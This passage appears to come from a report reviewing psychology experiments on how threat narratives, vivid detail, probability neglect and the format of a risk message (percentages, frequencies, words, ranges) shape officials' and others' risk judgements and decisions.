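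Details can make a threat more probable when they are evidence for it. If an informant names the shop where the group tried to buy explosives and the police confirm it, the rest of the informant's account becomes more credible. But if an analyst guesses which van the group will use, the full story becomes less likely to be true. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who makes a case more persuasive by guessing at an unknown motive. Officials need to know which details someone observed and which someone added to complete the account.

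### Statistics against individual cases

People also infer probabilities from stories about individuals, even when they have a statistic. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, told 277 German students about an invented disease and a vaccine against it. Depending on the group, the students learned that 5% or 40% of vaccinated people suffered adverse events, and saw the figure as a grid of 100 coloured symbols. They then read 20 posts from an online bulletin board. Either one post (5%) or eight (40%) described an adverse event, such as a week of fever, so the posts either matched the statistic or contradicted it.

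The students judged, in varying order, how likely an adverse event was and how risky the vaccination was. The table gives standardised regression coefficients for the statistic and the posts. A larger coefficient means that the students' answers depended more on that source.

| Question | Weight of the statistic | Weight of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a percentage, asked first | 0.81 | 0.15 |
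| Probability in words on a seven-point scale, asked first | 0.56 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Riskiness on a sliding scale, asked first | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Riskiness, asked after probability | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Students who gave a percentage relied mostly on the statistic, while those who began by judging riskiness relied more on the posts. The posts raised perceived risk more than they lowered it, but moved the percentages about equally in both directions. About 96% of students could still repeat the statistic afterwards. As Betsch and colleagues acknowledge, a question that asks for a percentage may prompt people to recall the one they just read. An official who answers "5%" may likewise be repeating the analysts' figure without accepting it.

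Risk depends on severity as well as probability, so a person can reasonably call a vaccination riskier because its side effects are worse. A reader might learn more about severity from eight bad experiences than from one. But the posts still affected perceived risk when Betsch and colleagues accounted for how severe the students thought the adverse events were. The researchers had also chosen bad experiences that other readers rated as only moderately severe and emotional.

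In a second experiment, 464 people recruited online learned that the rate of adverse events was 20%, and most then read 10 or 20 posts. Perceived risk rose with the share of posts that reported adverse events, but not with the number of posts, so four bad experiences out of 10 had about the same effect as eight out of 20. Betsch and colleagues conclude that readers treated the posts as a second sample with its own probability. That would be sensible if the two samples were similar in size, but if a 5% statistic came from 10,000 vaccinations, adding 20 posts with eight bad experiences would raise it only to 5.07%.

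Readers might give weight to the posts because they assume an experimenter wouldn't show them anything irrelevant. To test this, Betsch and colleagues let some people skip the posts. About 78% chose to read them anyway, and the effect was just as strong as when reading was required. It was also about as strong when the statistic came after the posts. Betsch and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out the explanation completely, because they still supplied all the material.

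The difference between probability and perceived risk matters because people seem to act on perceived risk. In the second experiment, people who thought the vaccination was riskier were less willing to have it (a correlation of −0.41), but percentage estimates did not correlate with willingness. That contrast may be exaggerated, because everyone had received the same 20% figure and had little reason to give different percentages. In the first experiment, where the statistic varied, percentages did predict willingness, though less well than perceived risk did. Officials who behave similarly could correctly report that analysts put the risk at 5% and still decide as though it were much higher.

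Asking for the probability first is an easy precaution. It cut the weight of the posts on perceived risk from 0.43 to 0.16 in the first experiment and from 0.38 to 0.20 in the second. However, all the choices were hypothetical and concerned an invented disease. The posts also described things that had already happened to someone, so they offered a small sample of real outcomes. A threat narrative about a future attack offers no such sample, so readers have even less reason to treat it as evidence of frequency. The experiments can't show whether readers do so anyway.

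### Do stories beat statistics?

Communicators often assume that a story will persuade people better than a statistic. In one well-known experiment, which Betsch and colleagues cite, a few brief personal accounts influenced students' choice of courses far more than average course ratings did. But the wider literature is divided. Clark, Green and Simons (2019), in *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, cite two reviews that favour narratives, and an experiment and a meta-analysis that favour statistics. (A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies.)

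Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis in which Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and anecdotes on intentions. That fits the vaccination experiments, where the statistic was the main influence on the percentages people gave, while the posts had most effect on perceived risk, which predicted intentions better than the percentages did. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same people, depending on whether they ask about beliefs or intentions.

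Fansher and colleagues report that a more recent and somewhat broader meta-analysis by Freling and colleagues found that anecdotes can be more persuasive than statistics when the consequences are serious, and when people are deciding for themselves rather than for others. For an official deciding about a bombing, the threat is grave, which should favour the anecdote, but the decision is mainly about other people's safety, which should make the anecdote less persuasive.

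Evidence that vividness alone affects judgment is weaker. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". They blamed confusion over the effect partly on the many ways researchers had tried to make messages vivid. Taylor and other colleagues later ran two experiments in which people judged vivid messages more persuasive, but these messages changed their attitudes no more than plainer ones did. This may help explain why communicators have such faith in vividness.

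Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and reached a more positive conclusion about vividness. Vivid messages moved attitudes by an average of 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means that a random person who saw the vivid message would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who saw the plain one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. When they removed the most extreme results, the averages fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

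Even those figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments with non-significant results that were published without the numbers needed to calculate their size. Their charts of the results were also lopsided, as they would be if researchers had left small, unsuccessful studies unpublished. A statistical test for this pattern fell just short of significance, and Blondé and Girandola judged publication bias unlikely, which seems too optimistic.

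Results also varied widely around the average, and vividness helped a great deal in some experiments but backfired in others. In one where it backfired, people who heard a concrete version of an editorial agreed with it less than those who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the colourful material distracted them from the argument. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, propose that a vivid message brings more information to mind, and that its effect depends on whether that information favours the message. This would explain the successes, failures and null results. If they are right, a vivid description of men carrying a bomb past the front desk could reassure an official who knows how well the building screens visitors.

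Blondé and Girandola found that vividness had larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message, though only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions had the necessary data. Vividness also changed attitudes more on positive topics, such as products for sale, than on negative ones, such as disease, which counts against the idea that frightening detail makes threat narratives persuasive. But vividness had larger effects on intentions in experiments that used testimonials than in the others.

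These doubts weaken the other findings less than one might expect. Blondé and Girandola pooled measures of attitude and intention, but none of judged probability. The Istanbul forecasters read a single plain sentence about Poland, and the vaccination posts were mostly dull. In both studies, people responded to the causes or individual cases described, and colourful writing had little effect. An agency that removed the adjectives and photographs from its threat reports would therefore leave much of the problem in place, because a plainly written chain of causes can still seem more likely than it is.

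Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and members of the public. Fadlallah, El-Jardali and colleagues (2019), in *Using narratives to impact health policy-making*, searched for studies of real policy decisions and found 18. Most were case studies of very low quality, and none formally tested whether the stories had made a difference. In one case, stories led insurers to pay widely for a breast cancer therapy that later proved ineffective. In another, a story exaggerated the risk of a medical procedure, and the resulting limits on its use deprived many patients of its benefits. The review included only cases in which someone had deliberately used a story to influence policy, so it can't show how often policy-makers hear such a story and decide on the statistics anyway.

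## Why a frightening outcome makes its probability count for less

Probability neglect is a failure to adjust a judgement or decision when the probability of the outcome changes. An official can believe the analysts' estimate that an attack has a 5% chance of happening, repeat it correctly in a meeting, and then decide exactly as they would have at 0.1%. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) describes people who concentrate on the outcome and hardly consider its chance. He distinguishes them from people who rely on the availability heuristic, who try to judge the probability but get it wrong. For example, a detailed story may lead an official to think an attack is likelier than the analysts' 5%.

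Ignoring a probability and misjudging it are hard to tell apart in practice, as Sunstein admits. He reports that people will pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, and he thinks images of terrorism keep them from thinking about probability. But the word "terrorism" might also have made an attack seem more likely. Experiments that state the probability and then vary it provide better evidence.

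*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposes that emotion plays a role in risky choice that most theories leave out. On this theory, people neglect probability because fear responds to the outcome they imagine, and they picture a bomb the same way whether its probability is 1% or 10%. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a painful electric shock. Their physical arousal depended on how strong they expected the shock to be, but not on how likely it was. But feelings don't always determine choices. In a study of risky investments, the probabilities affected the prices people offered but had little effect on how worried they felt.

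### The price of avoiding a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether emotion weakens the effect of probability on choices. In their experiment on losses, participants imagined a study in which they might lose $20 or receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said what they would pay to avoid taking part. The table shows the median answers, as reported by Sunstein.

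| Possible outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Either price for avoiding the shock could be reasonable by itself, but the two are inconsistent. Someone who hates shocks might sensibly pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance, but should then pay several hundred dollars to avoid a 99% chance, while someone who would pay only $10 at 99% should pay about 10 cents at 1%. Each participant saw only one probability, so the inconsistency is between groups.

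Psychologists often describe such results with a weighting function, which converts a stated probability into the weight it receives in a decision. A simple version uses the formula that Mandel and Barnes fitted to the Canadian forecasts, but with an exponent below 1, which moves probabilities towards 50% instead of away from it. If prices are proportional to weights, the exponent is about 0.63 for the cash prices, so 1% counts as 5% and 99% as 95%. For the shock prices it is about 0.08, so 1% counts as 41% and 99% as 59%.

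People can also give a probability too much weight without neglecting it. In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009) asked some students to choose between, for example, buying insurance for £20 and running a 1% risk of losing luggage worth £400. Other students saw the same amounts and probabilities as plain gambles. The students who considered insurance were more cautious, and gave too much weight to small, medium and moderately large probabilities. Kusev and colleagues found evidence that the exaggeration depends on how easily people can remember similar events. If guards are worth hiring only when the risk is above 4%, an official who triples every estimate would hire them at 2% but not at 0.1%, while an official who neglects probability would hire them at both.

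In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) looked for probability neglect within individuals. Students in Basel said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects. They then chose between drugs that carried different risks, and between gambles in which their own prices replaced the side effects. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. A 15% chance of fever is then an expected loss of 3 francs, and a 10% chance of insomnia is an expected loss of 2.50 francs. A student who considers the probabilities should choose the drug that may cause insomnia, while one who looks only at the outcomes should choose the drug that may cause fever.

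In the first study, the 40 students reversed their choice from one version to the other 46% of the time. A rule that ignores probabilities and avoids the worse outcome best described 45% of the students when they chose between drugs, but only 5% when they chose between sums of money. In a later study of 96 students, the same rule best described 76% when they chose between drugs and 21% when they chose between sums of money.

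The later study also recorded which information the students uncovered on a screen before choosing. When comparing drugs, they looked at side effects about 4.5 times per choice and at probabilities 4.0 times. When the choice involved money, they looked at amounts and probabilities about 5.5 times each. So most students who chose as if they ignored the probabilities had probably looked at them. Pachur and colleagues also found that a model with a flattened weighting function explained the drug choices about as well as a rule that ignored probability altogether. "Neglect" may therefore be too strong a word.

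### Is emotion the cause?

McGraw, Shafir and Todorov challenged the emotional explanation in 2010. One reason to doubt it is that an amount of money is already a number, so anyone can work out 10% of 25 francs. It is much less clear what 10% of insomnia is worth. People might therefore give probability less weight whenever the outcome isn't money, even if it doesn't frighten them.

Pachur and colleagues' second study gives this objection some support. They replaced the side effects with pleasant hotel extras, such as a balcony or a sauna. A rule that ignores probabilities best described the choices of 39% of the 80 students when they chose between extras, against 4% when they chose between sums of money. Yet students said the extras would make them only about one point happier, on a ten-point scale, than the equivalent money.

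A fairer test compares outcomes that are equally hard to price. Sunstein divided 83 law students into groups and asked what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, while the others also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful.

| Description of the cancer | Average price at 1 in 1,000,000 | Average price at 1 in 100,000 |
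|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 |
| Emotional | $133 | $241 |

When the risk was ten times higher, the average price was 173% higher with the plain description and 81% higher with the emotional one. Sunstein calls this difference suggestive, but it was not statistically significant. The dollar increases were nearly the same, at $123 and $108, so the emotional description may simply have added about $50 to whatever people would otherwise have paid. The experiment does show that neither group came close to paying ten times as much for the higher risk.

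Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, compared lung cancer with car crashes, which people dread less. They showed 85 psychology students identical graphs of how many times higher a risk became, labelled either as cancer from smoking or as crashes from speeding. The students rated the cancer risks higher overall. Their cancer ratings rose clearly from the low to the high risk levels, but less than their crash ratings did, so their sensitivity was reduced but not absent. However, the rating scale had a fixed maximum, so ratings that started higher had less room to rise.

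In a second study, Heard and Rakow gave 100 students and university staff the information as a graph, a table or a single sentence. Across the three formats, people were again less sensitive to the level of risk when the outcome was cancer. Analysed separately, the effect was significant for the sentence, fell short of significance for the table, and was small and non-significant for the graph. A direct test found no significant difference between the formats, though the study was too small to detect a modest one. The students in the first study had all used graphs and showed the effect clearly, so these results don't establish that graphs restore sensitivity.

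Heard and Rakow also found no such effect in other data they had collected on a different cancer and a different accident. They report that a large preregistered replication by Klein and colleagues in 2018 failed to reproduce one of Rottenstreich and Hsee's key findings. Emotion probably reduces sensitivity to probability in some conditions, but nobody has established what those conditions are. The striking results for electric shocks are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

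### One in 100,000 or one in 10 million

People can also disregard differences between probabilities because the numbers mean little to them. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) examined how people judge the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, it found that people would pay, on average, about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The result was similar for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

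Each person in these comparisons saw only one of the risks. Most people know that 1 in 100,000 is worse than 1 in a million, but either figure looks small when seen alone. Psychologists call this a problem of evaluability, because people can't easily judge how good or bad such a number is without something to compare it with. Kunreuther and colleagues conclude that people can distinguish low probabilities if they get fairly rich context, especially other risks on the same probability scale. For instance, people can compare the plant's risk with that of a fatal car accident, which they already have some feeling for.

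Comparisons don't always solve the problem. Sunstein cites a study in which people considered two reductions in the risk of serious injury, one three times as large as the other, and would pay only 20% more for the larger one. In other experiments, people responded much more strongly to nuclear waste than to radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was identical. The difference between nuclear waste and radon had nearly as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After the researchers added comparisons with normal risk levels, it still had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

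Insensitivity to small probabilities can also lead people to do too little. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes insurance experiments in which many people bid nothing for cover, apparently because they treated the chance of a loss as zero. Sunstein reports that 90% of people in one study said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, or two a day for about 55 years, that is a 1% chance of death. People often seem to sort risks into safe and unsafe, so a small change in how a risk is presented could move it from one group to the other.

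### From private fear to public policy

Sunstein applies this psychology to government. He argues that when a harm arouses strong emotions, people's demand for protection depends too little on its probability, and that governments respond to this demand. Journalists and interest groups can increase it by publicising the worst case. Governments will therefore tend to regulate frightening hazards even when the harm is very unlikely. Because the benefit of a safeguard depends on the probability of the harm, some of these rules will cost far more than they are worth, while less frightening dangers get too little attention. Sunstein concludes that agencies should have to examine probabilities before they regulate, and that neglecting them may already be unlawful under many American statutes.

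The link between public fear and regulation is plausible, but Sunstein's examples don't prove that probability neglect was responsible. In the summer of 2001, American news coverage of shark attacks alarmed the public and eventually led to new regulations, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. Readers may have ignored the probability of an attack or believed that attacks were becoming common. Sunstein acknowledges that he can't demonstrate the effect rigorously and that the two explanations are hard to separate in particular cases.

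His asbestos example is harder to explain as a misjudged probability. The Environmental Protection Agency's own figures implied that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years, at a cost of $128 million to $277 million. The agency had this estimate and still adopted the ban, which a court later struck down. But the example doesn't show that fear was the agency's reason.

The case for making agencies state the probability is stronger than that for any particular psychological explanation, because the requirement would expose misjudged probabilities as well as neglected ones. The US Supreme Court took a step in this direction in a case about workplace chemicals, when it suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would not be significant enough to regulate, while a one-in-a-thousand chance might be.

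Sunstein allows two main exceptions. The first is that when nobody can assign a probability, it may be reasonable to concentrate on the worst case, and he thinks this may have been true of the anthrax letters in 2001. The second is that fear is itself a harm and can lead people to take wasteful precautions. If the relief from fear that guards provide is worth F, the guards are worth their cost when C < epL + F, which can hold even when p is tiny. An official who relies on this reasoning should be able to roughly estimate F.

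### The same decision at 1% and at 10%

Suppose an official buys an alarm system when the estimated risk is 1%, and would also have bought it at 10%. As with the locked side door, a low threshold for acting could explain both choices. If the system costs $250,000 and would prevent half of a $100 million loss, it is worth buying at any probability above 0.5%. A colleague who suspects the official is ignoring probability should therefore ask whether the official would still buy it at an estimate below 0.5%, such as 0.1%.

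A colleague could also ask for the highest price the official would pay. The alarm system is worth up to $500,000 at 1% and up to $5 million at 10%. An official who would pay at most $2 million in either case is neglecting probability, even though buying the system at its actual price is correct both times. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked for prices, so a low threshold can't explain their results. Heard and Rakow point out that it is hard to show that any one assessment of a risk is inappropriate, but two assessments can be too similar when only the probability differs.

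The rest of the security budget can also indicate whether an official is neglecting probability. If the $2 million guards would prevent half of the loss that remains after the alarm is installed, they are worth buying only when the probability is at least 8%. An official should then buy only the alarm at a probability of 1%, but both the alarm and the guards at 10%. Buying both at 1% would suggest neglect, unless the official has another reason for wanting the guards.

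These checks work only if the official sets the threshold before seeing the estimate. Otherwise, an official who wants the guards can claim a threshold of 0.5% when the estimate is 1%, then lower it to 0.05% when the estimate falls to 0.1%. A frightening report makes it easy to do this without noticing, because the official can keep raising the value they place on the loss.

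## Experiments on how the form of a risk message changes the decision

Analysts who put the chance of an attack at 5% can write "5%", "5 out of 100" or "highly unlikely", and can send the estimate alone or at the end of a page of evidence. The probability is the same in each case, so an official who hires guards whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 4% should always hire them. In experiments, people often make different decisions when the same probability is presented differently.

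The format of a risk message can change judgements in two ways. It can make readers respond more to the number, so that they treat a 20% risk as clearly worse than a 5% one, or it can make them more or less worried whatever the number is. The first effect helps an official who acts only when a risk exceeds a threshold, because the official can more easily see which side of the threshold the risk is on. The second helps only an official who was already too calm or too alarmed. Experimenters have to vary the number as well as the format to tell the two effects apart, and not all of them did.

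### Intelligence reports with and without the evidence

Before his main experiments, Dieckmann checked how readers interpret a threat narrative alone. He gave 17 psychology graduate students the evidence about the militant group in Washington, without a probability, and asked for the lowest and highest probabilities they would consider reasonable. The averages were about 1.5% and 22%, but individual students differed much more. Across this plot and three similar ones, some gave ranges as high as 20% to 70%, and others went no higher than 0.01%.

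He then recruited 305 people from the area around Eugene, Oregon. Each read one version of the Washington report and rated the risk from 0 to 10. The probability was either 5% or 20%, presented in one of four formats. About half saw both the summary and the evidence, and the rest saw only the summary. The table gives the average ratings at 5% and 20%.

| Format | Summary only | Summary and evidence |
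|---|---|---|
| Words ("highly unlikely", "fairly unlikely") | 4.55 → 5.40 | 5.67 → 5.05 |
| Frequency (5 or 20 out of 100) | 4.05 → 5.17 | 5.24 → 5.32 |
| Percentage (5% or 20%) | 3.85 → 4.75 | 4.20 → 5.40 |
| Percentage with a range | 3.82 → 4.82 | 4.89 → 5.38 |
| All formats | 4.08 → 5.04 | 4.99 → 5.28 |

Raising the probability from 5% to 20% added about 0.6 points to perceived risk, and so did including the evidence. People who read the lower probability with the evidence therefore perceived about as much risk as people who read the higher probability without it.

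Giving a higher rating because of the evidence looks like counting it twice, since the analysts had already used it to reach their figure. But these readers knew nothing about the analysts' record, and someone who distrusts a bare number might reasonably take it more seriously after seeing the evidence behind it. Readers who saw the evidence did find the report more useful and the analyst more knowledgeable. Distrust of a bare number explains why evidence might raise a rating, but not why it should make the difference between 5% and 20% matter less. That difference changed the rating by almost a full point without the evidence and by only 0.3 points with it.

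The narrowing could be chance. Each group in the table had about 20 people, and random variation could easily produce a gap of that size even with all the formats combined. The differences between formats could also be chance. With the evidence present, ratings rose by 1.2 points in the percentage format and hardly at all in the frequency format, while readers of the verbal version rated the less likely attack as riskier. Percentages were the only format in which every kind of reader gave higher ratings to the higher probability, but Dieckmann says that a larger experiment should repeat the comparison.

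### What readers did with 1%, 5% and 10%

A risk rating mixes probability with severity, so Dieckmann next asked about probability directly. He gave 87 people, mostly graduate and law students, four reports each, on plots against a government building in Washington, a railway in Chicago, a passenger ship in New York and a sports event in Los Angeles. All four reports included evidence. One had no probability, and the others had probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%, assigned to the plots at random. The participants estimated the chance of each attack on a scale from 0 to 100%.

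The results depend heavily on the averaging method. The last column below uses one that gives little weight to extreme answers.

| Probability in the report | Mean estimate | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 25% |
| 1% | 22% | 5% |
| 5% | 24% | 7% |
| 10% | 26% | 15% |

Anyone who looked only at the means would conclude that the students had nearly ignored the number, because a tenfold increase raised their estimates by less than four percentage points. The typical estimates give a different impression. Many students stayed fairly close to the analysts' figure, and the scale was marked in steps of five, which may be why 1% became 5%. A minority gave far higher answers and pulled the means up. Adding a 1% estimate to a narrative reduced the typical answer from 25% to 5%, so the number had a large effect on most readers and little on some. (The report without a probability also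 left out the worst case, so the two versions differed in more than the number.)

Only 39% of the students gave estimates that rose consistently with the stated probabilities, and about a third did not rate the 10% attack as more likely than the 1% attack. Some may have had a reason, since the plots differed and a student might have thought a ship was easier to attack than a stadium. But to reverse the order, they had to disagree with the analysts by a factor of ten based on a one-page report.

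After reading all four reports, the students rated how credible the evidence was and how well it held together as a story. These ratings predicted their probability estimates about twice as strongly as the stated probability did (effect sizes of 1.06 and 0.54). Dieckmann concludes that the narrative affected perceptions more than the number did. He did not vary the quality of the evidence, however, which weakens this conclusion. As he acknowledges, students who already thought an attack likely may have rated the evidence credible for that reason. The stated probabilities also covered only a small part of the scale, and a wider range might have had more influence. In the Oregon experiment, where participants were randomly assigned to see the evidence or not, the number and the narrative had about equal effects.

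Analysts often prefer to give a range, such as a best estimate of 5% that could be as low as 1% or as high as 10%. Ranges reflect what analysts know more accurately, but they seem to have reduced the number's influence. Students who saw a range gave typical estimates of 22%, 13% and 24% for best estimates of 1%, 5% and 10%, compared with 29% when the report contained no number. Students who saw a single figure gave lower typical estimates at all three levels, though only slightly lower at 5%. Estimates also rose less steeply with the best estimate among students who saw a range than among those who saw a single figure, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The estimates of students who saw a range depended less on how credible they found the evidence. Dieckmann had expected the opposite and has no explanation for this result.

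Including a probability in a report can also reduce hindsight bias. In his last experiment, 81 people, mostly undergraduates, read that an attack had just taken place, and then saw a report written three weeks earlier. They estimated how likely they would have thought an attack was if they had read the report at the time. The average was 61% when the report gave no probability, and 43%, 48% and 53% when it gave 1%, 5% and 10%. All four averages were much higher than those of students who read the reports without knowing the outcome. Readers blamed the analysts about equally whether or not the report gave a probability.

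### Readers who are less at ease with numbers

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use basic mathematics and probability. Dieckmann measured it with a 15-question test, and it accounts for some of the disagreement among his readers. Among the 87 students, the stated probability had about seven times as much effect on someone at the 75th percentile of the test as on someone at the 25th. The perceived quality of the evidence had about half as much effect on the more numerate student as on the less numerate one. Less numerate people also gave higher estimates overall.

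Dieckmann and colleagues reported that people at every level of numeracy could use a stated probability when the forecast came without a narrative, but the less numerate relied on the narrative when there was one. This suggests that less numerate people can tell a larger number from a smaller one but find a story easier to use when they have both. Dieckmann doubts that officials would accept a number by itself, since most would want to know how the analysts had reached it. Without the narrative, officials would also lose the threat model, which they need to choose a measure.

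An agency can't reliably find the format that works for readers by asking which one they prefer. At the 5% level, the less numerate Oregon readers found the report more useful and the analyst more trustworthy when the probability was given as a frequency. Yet they did not consistently rate 20 out of 100 as riskier than 5 out of 100.

None of these readers was an official. The graduate students may be about as educated as officials, but they had no staff to question, no budget to protect and no experience of how often the threats in such warnings never materialize. They also scored well on the numeracy test, averaging 12 out of 15, so the less numerate among them did not struggle with percentages. Differences found in a group like this could well appear among senior officials too, but that is a guess.

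### "20% likely" and "20 out of 100"

Unlike Dieckmann's readers, mental health clinicians regularly make decisions much like the official's as part of their job. They judge whether a patient is too likely to harm someone to leave hospital. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent case summaries to all 1,487 members of an American association of psychiatrists who work with the law, and 409 replied.

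Slovic and colleagues found that clinicians judged a patient more dangerous when a report gave the risk as a frequency than when it gave the equivalent probability. The clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital when the report put the risk at "20 out of 100 patients" than when it said "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the images that frequencies bring to mind. Someone who reads "20 out of 100" may picture twenty people committing violent acts, while "20% likely" describes one patient who will probably not be violent.

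No risk threshold can justify keeping a patient after reading one version and discharging the same patient after reading the other. But the experiment can't show which version leads to the better decision. That depends on how bad it is to release one patient who turns violent, compared with holding four who would have harmed nobody.

Clinicians also judged the same patients less likely to be violent when the answer scale had more room for small probabilities. Training in how to make such judgements did not remove the effect, and neither did asking for frequencies. A figure such as 10% may therefore partly reflect the scale the expert was given. The Canadian intelligence analysts, for instance, had no option between 0 and 1 in 10. If they responded as the clinicians did, a finer scale might have lowered some of their smallest estimates.

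If frequencies have more effect because they evoke frightening images, a vivid description of the violence should have a similar effect. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Communicating violence risk* with 226 experienced clinical psychologists interested in forensic work. Both the frequency format and the vivid description made psychologists more cautious about the patient, but only if they worked in forensic facilities.

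The two effects appeared in the same people, as one would expect if they had the same cause. However, the theory did not obviously explain why everyone else was unaffected, and a result found in only part of a sample is more likely to be due to chance than one found throughout it. Perhaps a description brings back more memories for psychologists who treat violent offenders. If so, the people with the most experience of a danger would be the most easily swayed by how someone describes it, which would concern anyone who relies on specialists. The finding needs to be tested in a larger study before an agency acts on it.

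A small experiment that Peters describes in *Numeracy and risk perception* complicates the idea that frequencies cause overreaction. Readers learned that either "10%" or "10" of every 100 patients like Mr Jones would commit an act of violence after discharge. The wording made no real difference to the more numerate readers, who rated his risk at 3.7 and 3.8 on average. The less numerate gave 2.5 for the percentage and 3.9 for the frequency. If the more numerate are the standard, the less numerate underestimated the risk when it was given as a percentage and rated it about right when it was given as a frequency.

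This result does not necessarily contradict Dieckmann's finding that percentages worked best, because the two experiments measured different things. Peters's readers were all given the same 10% risk, so their ratings show how worried each format made them, but not whether either format would have helped them tell 10% from 20%. Dieckmann varied the number and found that, when readers also had the evidence, percentages helped them more than frequencies did. A frequency may alert readers who would otherwise overlook a small percentage, yet be no better for comparing two risks.

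### Numbers in place of words

Many intelligence agencies avoid expressing probabilities as numbers because they believe numbers make a guess look scientific. They worry that an official who reads "65%" might trust it too much, take a risky action and see no need to wait for better information. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether this worry was justified, using 407 participants at two American military colleges. Most were lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents, and the rest included civilian officials and foreign officers.

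In the first of their two experiments, 208 of these officials considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid to a local force. The experiment randomly varied whether the probabilities were given in words or numbers, and whether they were favourable, middling or unfavourable. The officials rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7. The other 199 officials saw only the middling version of the hostage rescue. In that version, analysts thought it "likely", or 65% likely, that the hostages were at a compound in Syria, and "very likely", or 80% likely, that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were there.

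The results did not support this fear. Among the 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The 208 officials also supported the middling rescue less when they saw numbers, by 0.92 points, but across all their scenarios numbers lowered support by only 0.10 points, which was not significant. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes only from the rescue story, though two separate groups of officials showed the effect. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers led to more caution across the scenarios as a whole.

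Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials thought more carefully about the risks or simply disliked acting on numbers. The numbers may have let them calculate the chance of success. The rescue succeeds only if the hostages are there and the soldiers get them out, and multiplying the two probabilities, 65% and 80%, gives 52%. The phrases "likely" and "very likely" can't be multiplied, and together they sound much better than an even chance. The analysts also warned that the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages if the raid failed, so an official who did the calculation had good reason to hesitate.

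The verbal version may also have made the raid sound safer. The numerical version gave a 35% chance of harming civilians, while the verbal version called such harm "unlikely". In an earlier review that Friedman and colleagues use for a different part of their study, people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Officials who read the verbal version saw a scale that placed the seven permitted terms in order, which should have limited the misunderstanding but probably did not remove it. If so, numbers improved the decision by correcting a wrong impression, without otherwise making people more careful.

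The numbers did little to sharpen the difference in support between good and bad prospects. Among the public, support fell by 0.39 points in the unfavourable versions, but it also fell by 0.16 in the favourable ones, where a sharper distinction should have raised it. The gap therefore widened by only about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and among the officials it barely changed. The numbers mostly lowered support, especially when the prospects were middling. All the groups also read a short account of the mission, so the experiment can't show how officials would weigh a number against a story.

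In the second experiment, officials estimated probabilities themselves. Those who answered in numbers were less accurate than those who chose from seven phrases, with Brier scores 14% worse, because they gave more extreme answers. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers converted phrases into numbers, since another conversion method reduced it to 6%. Among officials who scored better than the median, there was no significant difference. An agency can therefore give its officials numbers without much worry, but should be more careful about asking untrained people to produce them.

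### Climate forecasts at the Paris conference

People who have followed an issue for years usually have a probability in mind before an analyst gives them one. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation. Each estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would be less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C. They then saw what 30 climate models projected if emissions stayed roughly constant through the century, and estimated the probabilities again for that case.

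About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, and 61% moved towards them. Another 18% did not change any of their four answers. On average, the policymakers' second answers were closer to their own first estimates than to the forecasts. Business students preparing for a mock climate negotiation started from similar beliefs but moved further, and 25% of them adopted the forecasts almost exactly.

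The policymakers were more confident in their first estimates than the students were. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident ones gave final estimates further from the forecasts. The negotiators' final estimates were further away still, regardless of how confident they were. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that some negotiators may have been reluctant to give an answer that differed from their country's position. If so, their answers may not reflect what they privately believed.

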